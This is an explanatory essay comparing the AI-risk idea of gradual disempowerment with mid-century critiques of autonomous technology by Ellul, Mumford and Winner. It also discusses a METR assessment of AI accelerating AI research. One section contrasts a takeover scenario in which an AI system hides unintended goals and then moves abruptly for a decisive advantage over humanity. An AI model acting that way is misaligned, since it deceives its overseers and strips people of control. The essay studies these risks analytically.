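# Gradual disempowerment, "Moloch" and the older critique of autonomous technology

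## What the older critics and the recent AI writers claim

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology as a whole develops by its own logic and escapes human direction. Novelists and philosophers returned to it throughout the nineteenth century, and it became a major theme of social criticism in France and the United States between the 1950s and the 1970s. Gradual disempowerment is a newer idea from research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It means the permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step. The name dates from January 2025, but writers on AI had already been describing parts of the process for more than twenty years.

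In both accounts, people lose control of their society without anyone having to seize power. The older critics had factories, bureaucracies, nuclear weapons and early computers in mind, while the recent writers are thinking about software that can do most of the work people do. The two groups may be describing one process at different stages, or two processes that are only superficially similar.

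### The older critics

The worry is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, evolving far faster than animals, and predicted that people would one day be to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05, revised 1920), the German sociologist Max Weber made the more sober claim that the economic order of machine production determines the life of everyone born into it. Peter Baehr notes that the 1930 English translation made Weber's image of an "iron cage" commonplace in the social sciences.

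By the middle of the twentieth century such statements were common. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) collected them from poets, physicists and philosophers. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that the forces of technology had outgrown people's ability to make decisions. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith warned Americans that they were becoming the servants of the machine they had created to serve them. Herbert Marcuse argued in 1964 that the comforts of industrial society were taking away people's will to oppose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* lists him among the century's critical writers on the subject.

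The French writer Jacques Ellul was one of three who developed the theme at length. His main book on it appeared in 1954 and in English translation in 1964. He held that "technique", his word for efficient methods of every kind, grows out of earlier technique with little need for anyone to decide that it should, and that it follows only its own laws. He wrote that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

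Lewis Mumford, an American critic and historian of technology, blamed a particular kind of technology and the politics that came with it. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), he distinguished small-scale production directed by the craftsman or farmer from centralised systems. The centralised systems, he wrote, began in the fourth millennium BC by making people the parts of "human machines" such as work gangs, armies and bureaucracies. He later called such an organisation a megamachine. He thought that centralised technology had now returned, that automation was freeing it from its old dependence on disobedient people, and that the public was accepting it in return for a "magnificent bribe" of goods and comforts.

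Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, was more guarded than either. He called the idea of technology out of control "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asked why so many intelligent people had come to believe it. His answer relies on two processes that don't require a machine with a will. In technological drift, unintended consequences accumulate until nobody is in control. In reverse adaptation, people adjust their goals to fit the technical means available.

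### Three terms

Winner used "autonomous technology" as a label for every claim that technology is no longer under human control. He took "autonomous" from moral and political philosophy, where it means self-governing. If any outside law ought to govern technology, that law is presumably human will, so calling technology autonomous means that human will does not govern it. Someone can believe this without believing that machines will develop wishes of their own, which is the version that the political theorist George Kateb ridiculed.

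Ellul's "technique" covers more than machinery. He defined it as all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency", so a filing system or a method of training athletes counts as much as a lathe. Critics complained that a concept this broad no longer matched the word "technology". Winner had doubts about "absolute efficiency" but defended the breadth, because the ordinary meaning of "technology" had also widened. Webster's dictionary defined it in 1909 as the science of the industrial arts and in 1961 as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. In his own analysis, though, Winner used "technique" for human skills and procedures, "apparatus" for devices, and "organization" for factories, armies and the like, so "technique" has a narrower meaning in his book than in Ellul's.

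Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society. The first of these claims is the idea of autonomous technology. Winner defined the second strictly, as two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all patterns of social life, and that change in technology is the single most important source of social change. He found very few thinkers willing to say this outright (the anthropologist Leslie White was one), and "technological determinism" is mostly a label that critics attach to other people. Someone can hold one claim without the other. For example, a historian might think that steam power remade nineteenth-century society and also that investors and governments deliberately chose to build it.

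### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The central recent text is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), by Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and five co-authors. It addresses researchers who study how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. An 11-page version appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

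They borrow the word "alignment" from AI research, where it usually describes whether an AI system does what people want, and apply it to whole economies and governments too. An aligned system in this sense satisfies human preferences to a fair degree. It need not be just. The argument then runs in six steps:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and states, are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
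2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human action, such as voting, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both supports weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment spreads. Wealth, for instance, can buy influence over regulation, and the new rules can then produce more wealth.
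6. If the economy, culture and the state all drift together, people probably end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and at the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer a system, such as voting, boycotting a company, going on strike, or choosing one product over another. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's labour and cooperation, and it operates whether or not anyone is trying to steer. For example, a shop sells coffee to people who have wages to spend, and they have wages because employers need their work, so nobody in that chain has to care about the coffee drinker. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment matters more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because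 they have never lived without it.

Butler had noticed something similar in *Darwin Among the Machines*. He supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they needed people to feed, repair and reproduce them. His forecast therefore holds only while machines need people, and he allowed that they might eventually learn to reproduce by themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one healthy institution might not rescue another, because the links between institutions carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway both governments and public attitudes. A rescue can also move the problem somewhere else. If AI takes most jobs and the state shares out the proceeds, people have an income but depend on the state for it, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. This argument is one of the stronger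 parts of the paper because it addresses the natural objection that redistribution would solve the problem, though it doesn't show that every such rescue must fail.

The process could end in relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy by the usual measures. In either case, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as existential only if people have lost any realistic means of restoring their influence, so a rising share of automated work is not enough by itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots in practice, describes a different problem called situational disempowerment, in which a chatbot leaves some users with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements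 that are not really their own. Merely deferring to a chatbot does not count. Situational disempowerment is not enough to be existential either, and it is less permanent and structural than Kulveit's scenario. It could still contribute to that scenario if teams of people and AI that suffer from it outcompete people working alone.

### How this differs from an AI takeover

In the more familiar scenario, an AI system acquires goals its makers did not intend, perhaps hides them for a while, and then moves abruptly to gain a decisive advantage over humanity. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither hidden goals nor a sudden move. Each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks, but owners have reason to use AI in place of human judgement, because a firm that insists on human judgement loses business to one that does not. Safety research usually tries to make a single system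 follow its designers' intentions, and even complete success at that would not be enough to prevent this scenario.

*Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates how the early stages might feel. A financial firm adopts AI traders that beat its human ones, politicians win elections with AI advisers, and their rivals copy them. The adopters experience all this as success. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls, because the systems did have the better strategy. Signs that the measures of success were a poor stand-in for what is good for people appear only after that.

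The word "disempowerment" can refer to different scenarios. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses Kulveit's gradual account alongside one by Bales (2024), in which people lose power through an AI takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem is potentially very important but lists other reasons for doubt: advanced AI might help people solve it, and some futures in which people hold little power might still be good. It says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

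### Related work since 2002

The 2025 paper drew together ideas that had been around for some time.

- 2002: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, includes in a taxonomy of existential risks a slow one, in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or core values.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a civilisation that goes on growing after consciousness has disappeared from it, a "Disneyland with no children".
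- 2014: The blogger Scott Alexander publishes "Meditations on Moloch", about situations in which competitors each give up something they value to keep up, and all end worse off.
- 2016: Alexander's "Ascended Economy" imagines automated corporations that trade with one another and form self-sufficient sectors.
- 2019: Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argues in "What Failure Looks Like" that machine learning could bring a slow catastrophe by getting people what they can measure.
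- 2020: Andrew Critch and David Krueger urge researchers to study the side effects of many AI systems interacting. Krueger is also a co-author of the 2025 paper.
- 2023: Dan Hendrycks argues that evolutionary pressure will tend to favour selfish AI systems.
- 2024: Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates "decisive" AI risk from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

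Kulveit and colleagues discuss all of these except "Meditations on Moloch". Their own account is in one respect the least dramatic of the set, because it doesn't need a triggering event of the kind Kasirzadeh describes.

### What to ask of each pair of texts

Butler compared future people to well-kept horses and dogs, and Kulveit and colleagues compare them to cattle on an industrial farm, but writers can use similar images and hold quite different theories. Four questions help to separate the theories.

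Ellul argued that technique itself drives the process. Mumford attributed it to a human compulsion, as old as the pharaohs, to extend control, while Kulveit and colleagues attribute it to ordinary incentives and competition. These are different causes, and removing one might leave the others untouched.

Accounts of what happens to people vary widely. In Mumford's, citizens have food, housing, medical care and entertainment, but have given up choosing anything the system does not offer. Their condition is close to relative disempowerment and far from starvation.

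As a remedy, Butler's letter called for destroying every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. Mumford wanted to cut the system back until it allowed human alternatives. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening democratic control and doing basic research on how to align a whole civilisation. They expect the limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that accept them may fall behind those that do not, and they say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

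Some of the influence among the older critics is explicit. Winner took his central notion from Ellul, and Mumford mentions Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Whether the older critics influenced the recent AI writers is less clear. The survey of related work by Kulveit and colleagues includes a 2015 article on technological determinism by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, but not Ellul, Mumford or Winner. The question matters because two people who reach a conclusion independently give a reader more reason to take it seriously than a teacher and a pupil do, although even independent thinkers may have started from the same mistake.

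## Ellul's self-augmenting technique and the pressure to replace people

In *The Technological Society* (1954, with a French title meaning "technique, or the stake of the century"), Ellul went further than most of the older critics in explaining how technology could grow without anyone steering it. Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 economic argument starts from much the same observation, that people who turn down a more effective method tend to lose to people who adopt it. The two accounts differ mainly because Ellul assumed that the system would always need people.

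Ellul considered efficient methods ancient, since anyone who strikes a spark from flint in a consistent way is using a technique. But until the late eighteenth century, as Heystee (2023) explains in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, such methods covered only limited parts of life and spread slowly, and hardly anyone tried to improve them systematically. Communities could fit them into the way they already lived. Then five conditions came together, by chance rather than destiny in Ellul's view: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to reorganise, and a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities.

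Ellul often writes as if technique were a creature with plans. Heystee points out that Ellul did not mean this literally, since technique exists only in what people and machines do. His claims are easier to assess when read as claims about how people behave once they have an efficient method available.

### Automatism, and why refusing doesn't help

Ellul gave modern technique six main characteristics: automatism, self-augmentation, monism, the necessary linking of techniques, universalism and autonomy. (He added rationality and artificiality, but thought other writers had covered those well enough.)

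Automatism means that once one method is measurably the most efficient, people in effect have no choice but to adopt it. Suppose a postal service tests two ways of sorting letters, and one handles twice as many per hour at the same cost. Once the figures are in, the manager has no more to decide than someone working out whether four is greater than three. Heystee notes that people mostly welcome this because efficient methods win wars, produce more goods or save energy.

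The postal example is easy because everyone agrees on what to measure. If the faster method also injured more workers, someone would have to decide how to weigh injuries against speed, and measurement can't settle that. Ellul would reply that this decision isn't technical, and that such decisions matter less and less. That may be true, but it is a historical claim that doesn't follow from the definition of automatism.

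Ellul thought a group had no real choice about whether to adopt a more efficient technique. If it keeps to traditional or moral methods, it has to compete with others who use the efficient one, and it loses. It may win if it adopts the efficient method too, but only by giving up the freedom it was trying to protect.

This is an argument about competition, although Ellul did not develop it as one (Allan Dafoe later did). It applies only when a rival can take away something the group needs and efficiency decides who wins. A monastery that copies books by hand loses nothing when a nearby printer works faster, unless it lives by selling books. But an army that refuses rifles can lose to one that uses them.

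### The two laws of self-augmentation

Self-augmentation is the claim that new techniques come mainly out of existing ones. When the earlier discoveries are in place the next one follows almost of necessity, Ellul thought, and any sufficiently up-to-date person can make it. He stated two laws:

1. Within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible.
2. Technical progress tends to grow geometrically, not arithmetically.

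Ellul thought technical progress was irreversible except when a whole society collapses and its techniques disappear. He compared progress to counting, because it is always possible to add one. He meant this only of all techniques taken together, since a single field can hit a barrier, as aircraft did for a time with the speed of sound. The comparison shows only that progress can always continue, not that it will. He also argued that people have a reason to keep inventing, because industry uses up wood, coal, oil and even water, and only further invention can make up for the loss.

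An arithmetic progression adds a fixed amount at each step (2, 4, 6, 8), while a geometric one multiplies by a fixed factor (2, 4, 8, 16). Ellul had two mechanisms in mind for geometric growth.

The first is that solutions create problems. Kitchen units that grind up food waste make housework easier, but the waste pollutes the rivers. Making the water drinkable takes bacteria, which need a great deal of oxygen, so engineers must then find a way to oxygenate rivers. This example illustrates well how technique generates more technique, but it doesn't show geometric growth. If each solution leads on average to *r* further solutions, growth is geometric only when *r* stays above 1. Here each solution leads to one more, so *r* is exactly 1 and solutions accumulate at a steady pace.

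Combination is the more promising mechanism. Punched-card machines changed both the practice of statistics and the organisation of businesses. Modern propaganda, in Ellul's account, combined methods from communications, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government. A set of *n* techniques has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 techniques give 45 and 20 give 190. If a constant share of those pairs led to something useful, growth would be even faster than geometric. But most combinations are useless, and the useful ones may get harder to find once people have tried the obvious ones. Ellul gave examples but no measurements, so his second law is a conjecture about which of these effects is stronger.

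Ellul expected technique to grow unevenly, with some fields advancing quickly while others stalled. He thought nobody could know, even a short time in advance, where the next invention would come from. But he was sure that individual people would matter less. "Human beings are, indeed, always necessary," he wrote, but "literally anyone can do the job, provided he is trained to it."

### One system, everywhere

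The other four characteristics describe how far the process reaches. Ellul used "monism" to mean that techniques form a single whole with common features, so that the organisation of an office has something in common with the construction of an aircraft. He concluded that people cannot keep the good techniques and discard the bad. His main example was nuclear energy, where he argued that research had to produce a bomb first because a bomb is much simpler to make than a nuclear engine.

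In the same passage, Ellul conceded that governments paid for atomic research because they were preparing for war, and that the whole field would have stopped without their money. This is hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere that the existing state of technique alone determines what comes next, since a political decision determined whether this branch of technique would advance at all. He could answer that no state at war can ignore such a weapon, but then the cause is military rivalry rather than anything internal to technique.

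The necessary linking of techniques means that each one requires others. In Ellul's account of the industrial revolution, as Heystee presents it, productive machines needed new commercial methods to sell what they made, factories and their customers needed cities, and cities needed planning and mass entertainment to make them bearable. Universalism means that techniques spread across the globe and into every part of life, including art, which depends on finance and telecommunications to reach an audience.

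Autonomy sums up the rest, and in practice it means that technical change drives economic and political change more than the reverse. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, identifies perhaps Ellul's clearest example as automation, which industry and the military adopted because it had become possible, with the economic and political reasons following. Autonomy also has a moral side, in that engineers and administrators judge a method by whether it works and give no weight to outside objections.

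People remain in this system but have to fit into it. Ellul called the methods that make them fit "human techniques", including propaganda, vocational guidance and much of modern schooling. He criticised Mumford for admiring the printing press while deploring the vulgar newspapers it printed. Ellul argued that the newspapers were as technical as the press, and that they gave readers the satisfactions they needed to put up with life among machines and kept them from rebelling.

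### The economic argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues begin their economic case with two figures for the United States. Payment for labour has made up about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. (These overlap because the first divides GDP by who earns it and the second by who spends it.) So most income goes to people for working, and most output goes to people who chose to buy it. Implicit alignment in the economy depends on both.

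A sceptic could use the same figures to doubt that the labour share will fall now, since it held steady through electrification, the assembly line and the computer. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic. A calculator still needs someone who knows what to calculate. AI could supply that judgement too, and could also do whatever more complex job the displaced worker might have moved to. They take this point from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who distinguish technology that replaces workers from technology that changes what they do. The whole economic case depends on this point, because if some valuable work still requires people, those people could remain well paid however much other work is automated.

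They describe four pressures on firms, investors and workers:

- Competitive pressure. AI systems may come to make better and faster decisions than managers do about investment, supply chains and the use of resources.
- Scale. A human expert takes years to train and nobody can copy one. An AI system can be copied for the price of the computing power, and it works without rest.
- Governance gaps. Employers of people face minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, while users of AI face few equivalent costs.
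- Anticipatory disinvestment. People who expect AI to take over a skill stop learning it, and firms stop teaching it.

The governance gap is in principle the easiest of these to close, because a legislature could tax AI as heavily as labour. Anticipatory disinvestment is odder, because it can begin before the technology works. If students avoid translation because they expect machines to do it, there will be fewer good translators, and employers will have more reason to use even mediocre machines.

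Wages may give little warning that people are being replaced. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which the fraction of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, but it means that a few years of rising pay would not refute the theory.

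In relative disempowerment, the labour share drifts towards zero while people live comfortably on investments, state transfers or a basic income. GDP grows quickly, but more and more of the growth is in things that serve AI operations, such as computing infrastructure. Absolute disempowerment begins when those operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers then find it less profitable to maintain the goods and infrastructure that people need to survive. Some things could still be very cheap, so people might have endless entertainment but struggle to afford food.

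The link between wages and influence is probably the weakest part of the argument. Someone who loses a job but owns shares still has money, and can spend it on coffee rather than data centres. If people own all the AI systems, it is unclear who would outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues have two answers. Owners will delegate their decisions as well, because AI-run business will be too fast and complex to oversee, and some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Delegation seems plausible, but owners could delegate decisions and keep the power to take them back, and the argument requires that they lose that power too.

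### Two ways to be trapped

Both accounts hold that what works becomes compulsory. Kulveit and colleagues expect that firms and officials who resist the pressure to cut people out will eventually lose their places to those who don't. Ellul makes the same point about armies that refuse effective techniques.

The recent argument attributes the spread of the method to economic motives, which Ellul thought were secondary. Factory owners may have wanted to get rich, but he believed people moved to cities more fundamentally because efficient production and distribution required it. Heystee extends this to AI, suggesting that on Ellul's view image recognition and language software came from the need to process growing quantities of data, not from curiosity or financial incentives. This is hard to accept as a complete explanation. The growth in data explains why such software would be useful, but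 someone still had to pay for it, and presumably expected a return.

The bigger difference is that Ellul's system needs people as operators, technicians, soldiers and consumers, so a great deal of effort goes into training, soothing and adjusting them, whereas in the recent argument that effort stops being worthwhile. Ellul's theory therefore implies ever more education to fit people to the machinery, while anticipatory disinvestment implies less. Ellul also thought that consumers accept whatever technique can produce, so their wishes don't guide production much, although somebody still has to take the goods. Kulveit and colleagues think consumers' wishes do guide production today, and fear a future in which consumers no longer have the money to influence it.

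Heystee argues, against Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, that people who worry about AI getting out of control have overlooked that technology is already out of control. In Heystee's account, modern society pursues efficiency, which is not a human end, and people have no obvious way to make technique serve their purposes again.

But Heystee defines "out of control" as acting *counter* to human interests or purposes, and a system that doesn't aim at human interests may still serve them. Ellul had no equivalent of implicit alignment. He saw that the system needed people, but he treated this mostly as a reason it would reshape them and did not consider that it might also protect them. If so, the society he described in 1954 was better off than he thought and had more to lose.

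### AI that speeds up AI research

When AI systems help to build better AI systems, technique is producing technique about as directly as it can. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an attempt to measure this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR worked at the company for eleven weeks and took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

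METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 that index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

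METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be progressing at something like 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change.

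This is good evidence for the core of Ellul's idea of self-augmentation. A field's earlier products are now a major cause of its later ones, and someone has measured the effect, which Ellul never did.

It is weaker evidence for geometric growth. The headline figure would fit a line that becomes twice as steep and then stays straight as well as a curve that keeps bending upwards. The units of such an index are also partly a convention, so a straight line on it might correspond to geometric growth in something else. The test is whether each round of improvement keeps producing a larger one. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no strong diminishing returns either. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in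 which AI systems improve their successors with little human help. Mowshowitz calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. That would be a very pure case of Ellul's second law, but only in one field, and Ellul meant the law to apply to all techniques together.

The assessment also has limits. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where automatism should be strongest anyway. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. The company said the information could speed up other AI developers. This is slight evidence against Ellul, because if the state of the art alone determined the next discovery, there would be little point in hiding such information from competitors. Kulveit and colleagues would expect a company to hide it.

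A faster pace also doesn't show that human decisions have stopped mattering. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is an attempt to keep a human decision in the process. Ellul's theory implies that crossing it will change little, because a developer that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Mowshowitz, who is very worried about where this leads, still insists that the laboratories could choose to stop or that others could stop them.

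### Is technique too broad to test?

The most common complaint about Ellul's theory is that it is too broad to be proved wrong. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested in 1962 that the concept of technique was too broad. Matlack also cites a sociologist who thought the book's thesis unfalsifiable because it was largely true by definition, and the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who objected in 1984 that Ellul used technology to explain everything but didn't explain technology itself. In 2013 the critic Evgeny Morozov proposed that we stop talking about "Technology" with a capital T and ask what particular technologies do to people.

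Ellul's treatment of misuse shows that the complaint is fair. He maintained that the only technical use of a machine is the efficient one. Someone who uses a car carelessly or to kill a neighbour is therefore not making a technical use of it at all, so the act doesn't count as a bad use of technique. Under this definition, no example of people using technology badly or for odd purposes can count against the claim that technique leaves no choice about how to use it. The law of irreversibility is similarly hard to refute. A country that abandons one technology doesn't refute it, because the law applies only to techniques as a whole, and a society that abandons nearly all of them has presumably collapsed.

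Ellul found technique at work in jazz, Montessori schools and professional sport, and Matlack says that at face value these claims are "wild assertions and rotten sociology". A kinder reading is that Ellul exaggerated on purpose to show where things were heading. Matlack thinks the book's most serious weakness may be that it is hard to tell whether Ellul was describing society or drawing out the logic of an idea.

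Narrower versions of the claims can be tested. Researchers could check whether organisations that refuse an efficient method fail more often than those that adopt it, and whether a field's rate of improvement rises as its products feed back into it. METR's work bears on the second question. Kulveit and colleagues' claims are easier to test, since a statistician could detect a large, lasting fall in the labour share. But their claims can escape refutation too, because relative disempowerment can look like prosperity for a long time.

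### Ellul's answer to the charge of fatalism

Ellul denied in the book itself that nothing could be done, although many readers took that to be his view. He compared himself to a doctor in an epidemic who diagnoses a disease without wishing for it, and said he did not mean to show that people's actions are determined. His forecast was conditional. Matlack quotes him as writing that things would go as he described "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself" or if no other decisive event intervened.

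Ellul also regarded *The Technological Society* as half of an argument. He was a Protestant lay theologian as well as a sociologist, and he meant his theological books, which emphasize freedom and hope, to stand in tension with his sociological ones. Ellul doesn't mention this in the book, so most critics understandably read it by itself. He later lamented that nobody was using his studies together.

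The condition does mean that Ellul is not a strict fatalist. It also makes his theory even harder to refute, because if the forecast fails he can say that people asserted themselves. It is hard to reconcile with his argument about refusal, since he had already argued that people who assert themselves against an efficient method will lose.

Ellul came nearest to a remedy in his later essays, where he proposed an "ethics of nonpower" in which people agree not to do everything they are capable of, in private life and in public. Matlack observes that Ellul left it unclear how this ethics would take hold. By Ellul's own reasoning, a country or company that practised it alone would suffer for it. That was not a decisive objection for him, because as a Christian he expected a faithful life to involve resistance and suffering, and a person can choose to lose a contest for the sake of something better.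 Kulveit and colleagues can't easily give the same answer. If the people who hold back lose their influence to those who don't, their sacrifice does nothing to prevent the outcome Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

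## Mumford on automation and rulers' dependence on people

Ellul assumed that the technical system would always need people, but Lewis Mumford was less sure. Mumford's claim about automation and disobedient people in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* is probably the closest match between the older critics and the recent writers, because Kulveit and colleagues base much of their 2025 argument about the state on the same idea. However, Mumford recognized only some of the effects that rulers' dependence on people might have.

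### Two kinds of technics

"Technics" was Mumford's word for tools and machines together with the skills and organisation they involve. He thought that two kinds had existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small-scale and relies mostly on human skill and animal energy. Its power is limited, but it is widespread and undemanding, so it recovers well from disasters. Authoritarian technics is centralised and immensely powerful, but Mumford considered it inherently unstable.

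Mumford used "democratic" mainly to mean that final authority belongs to the whole community rather than to any part of it, not that a society holds elections. Such authority is easiest to maintain in small groups whose members know each other. A weaver in Damascus could decide how to weave even under a despot, while a modern citizen with a vote might have no say over any of the systems that supply food, work or transport.

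Ellul denied that people could keep the good techniques and discard the bad, so he did not accept that some technology could be democratic. Mumford's distinction between democratic and authoritarian technology is also hard to apply. He classed computers as authoritarian, along with nuclear bombs and space rockets. Zachary Loeb, in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, thinks Mumford would have seen the personal computer as a gadget that looks democratic but draws people further into the system. Loeb may be right, but if a device that gives individuals more power can be dismissed in this way, it is hard to see what kind of computer could count against Mumford's theory.

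### A machine made of people

Mumford's history of authoritarian technics starts with the pyramids. In *The First Megamachine* (1966), he argued that the workforce that built them was literally a machine. It fitted a standard engineering definition of a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with a specialised function, that transmits motion and performs work under human control. Mumford put its strength at 100,000 men, or roughly 10,000 horsepower. The workers had levers and inclined planes but no wheels or pulleys, yet they built the Great Pyramid so accurately that the sides of its base differ by only 7.9 inches.

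The king needed two organisations to run this machine. The priesthood kept the specialised knowledge, including the astronomy used to align the building, and the bureaucracy passed orders down without changing them. Together with the work gangs, they made up the megamachine.

It was powerful but fragile, because it worked only while people regarded the king's commands as beyond challenge. When they stopped, it collapsed. Mumford believed this happened soon after the Great Pyramids were built, in a revolt that left Egypt divided for centuries. Mumford (1967) wrote in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)* that "force alone was not enough", and that rulers needed the community's cooperation or at least its passive consent. Religion supplied much of that consent. Grain helped too, since whoever stored and distributed it could control a large dependent population, provided soldiers guarded the granary.

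The 1964 essay adds several more limits on ancient rulers. Farming occupied about 90% of the labour force, and farming villages resisted being absorbed into the system. Even the Roman Empire found it expedient to leave much local self-government in place once it had broken resistance and collected its taxes. Because wars supplied plenty of captives, rulers never bothered to invent machines to replace them.

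### The passage on automation

Mumford writes that in his own time, "mechanization, automation, cybernetic direction" have at last freed authoritarian technics from its dependence on "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient servomechanisms". Cybernetics is the study of control through feedback, and a servomechanism is a device that uses feedback to correct its own movements, such as automatic steering gear on a ship. Here Mumford uses the word for people, who were "still human enough" to have purposes that differed from the system's.

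So the passage contains the idea that automation removes a check on power, but not quite a theory of implicit alignment, which holds that institutions serve people because they depend on people's labour and cooperation. Mumford saw this dependence as a constraint on rulers, and in the Roman case it forced them to make a concession. He didn't argue in the essay that it also gave them a reason to build schools or keep people healthy. The recent account holds that automation removes much of the reason for decent government as well as an obstacle to tyranny.

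Mumford was also premature in writing, in 1964, as if rulers' dependence on people had already ended. Two years later, he noted in *The First Megamachine* that automated factories merely conceal "the human components essential even to automation". Perhaps he meant that the system had exchanged a mass of unwilling labourers for a smaller number of willing experts. *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)* (Mumford, 1970) supports this reading, describing a new elite of technicians, bureaucrats and scientists whose outlook suited the megamachine's requirements. Loeb reports that the same volume describes the modern megamachine as steadily eliminating its human parts.

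Mumford uses the idea of a "magnificent bribe" to explain why the public goes along with the system. Modern technics, unlike that of the pharaohs, follows the democratic principle that everyone should have a share of the goods. In return, people must ask for nothing else and take everything the system provides, in the quantities that suit the system rather than the person. By 1970 he thought that rewards, or seeming rewards, had partly replaced open coercion.

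This creates a problem for his theory. There is no reason to bribe someone whose refusal wouldn't matter, so the comforts of the 1960s suggest that the system still depended on ordinary people as workers, customers or voters. If automation had ended that dependence, the bribe should eventually have stopped. Mumford didn't pursue this implication in the essay, but Kulveit and colleagues do. What they call absolute disempowerment is roughly what happens to people after the bribe ends.

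Loeb proposes a different later stage called "megatechnic blackmail". For example, someone joins a social network because it is useful, then stays because leaving would mean losing touch with everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar with AI. As more of culture passes through AI systems, people who avoid them will miss more of it, and parts of it may become as hard to deal with without AI as the law is without a lawyer. This dependence keeps people in the system but creates no incentive to look after them.

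### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Kulveit and colleagues think that modern governments build roads, run schools and protect at least some rights mostly as a by-product of needing people, though the official reason is to serve the public. They cite Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state has a reason to extend political rights if it wants a motivated army drawn from the general population, and to educate its workers if it wants a competitive economy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that in South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education and the rule of law under autocratic governments helped to produce democracy two generations later.

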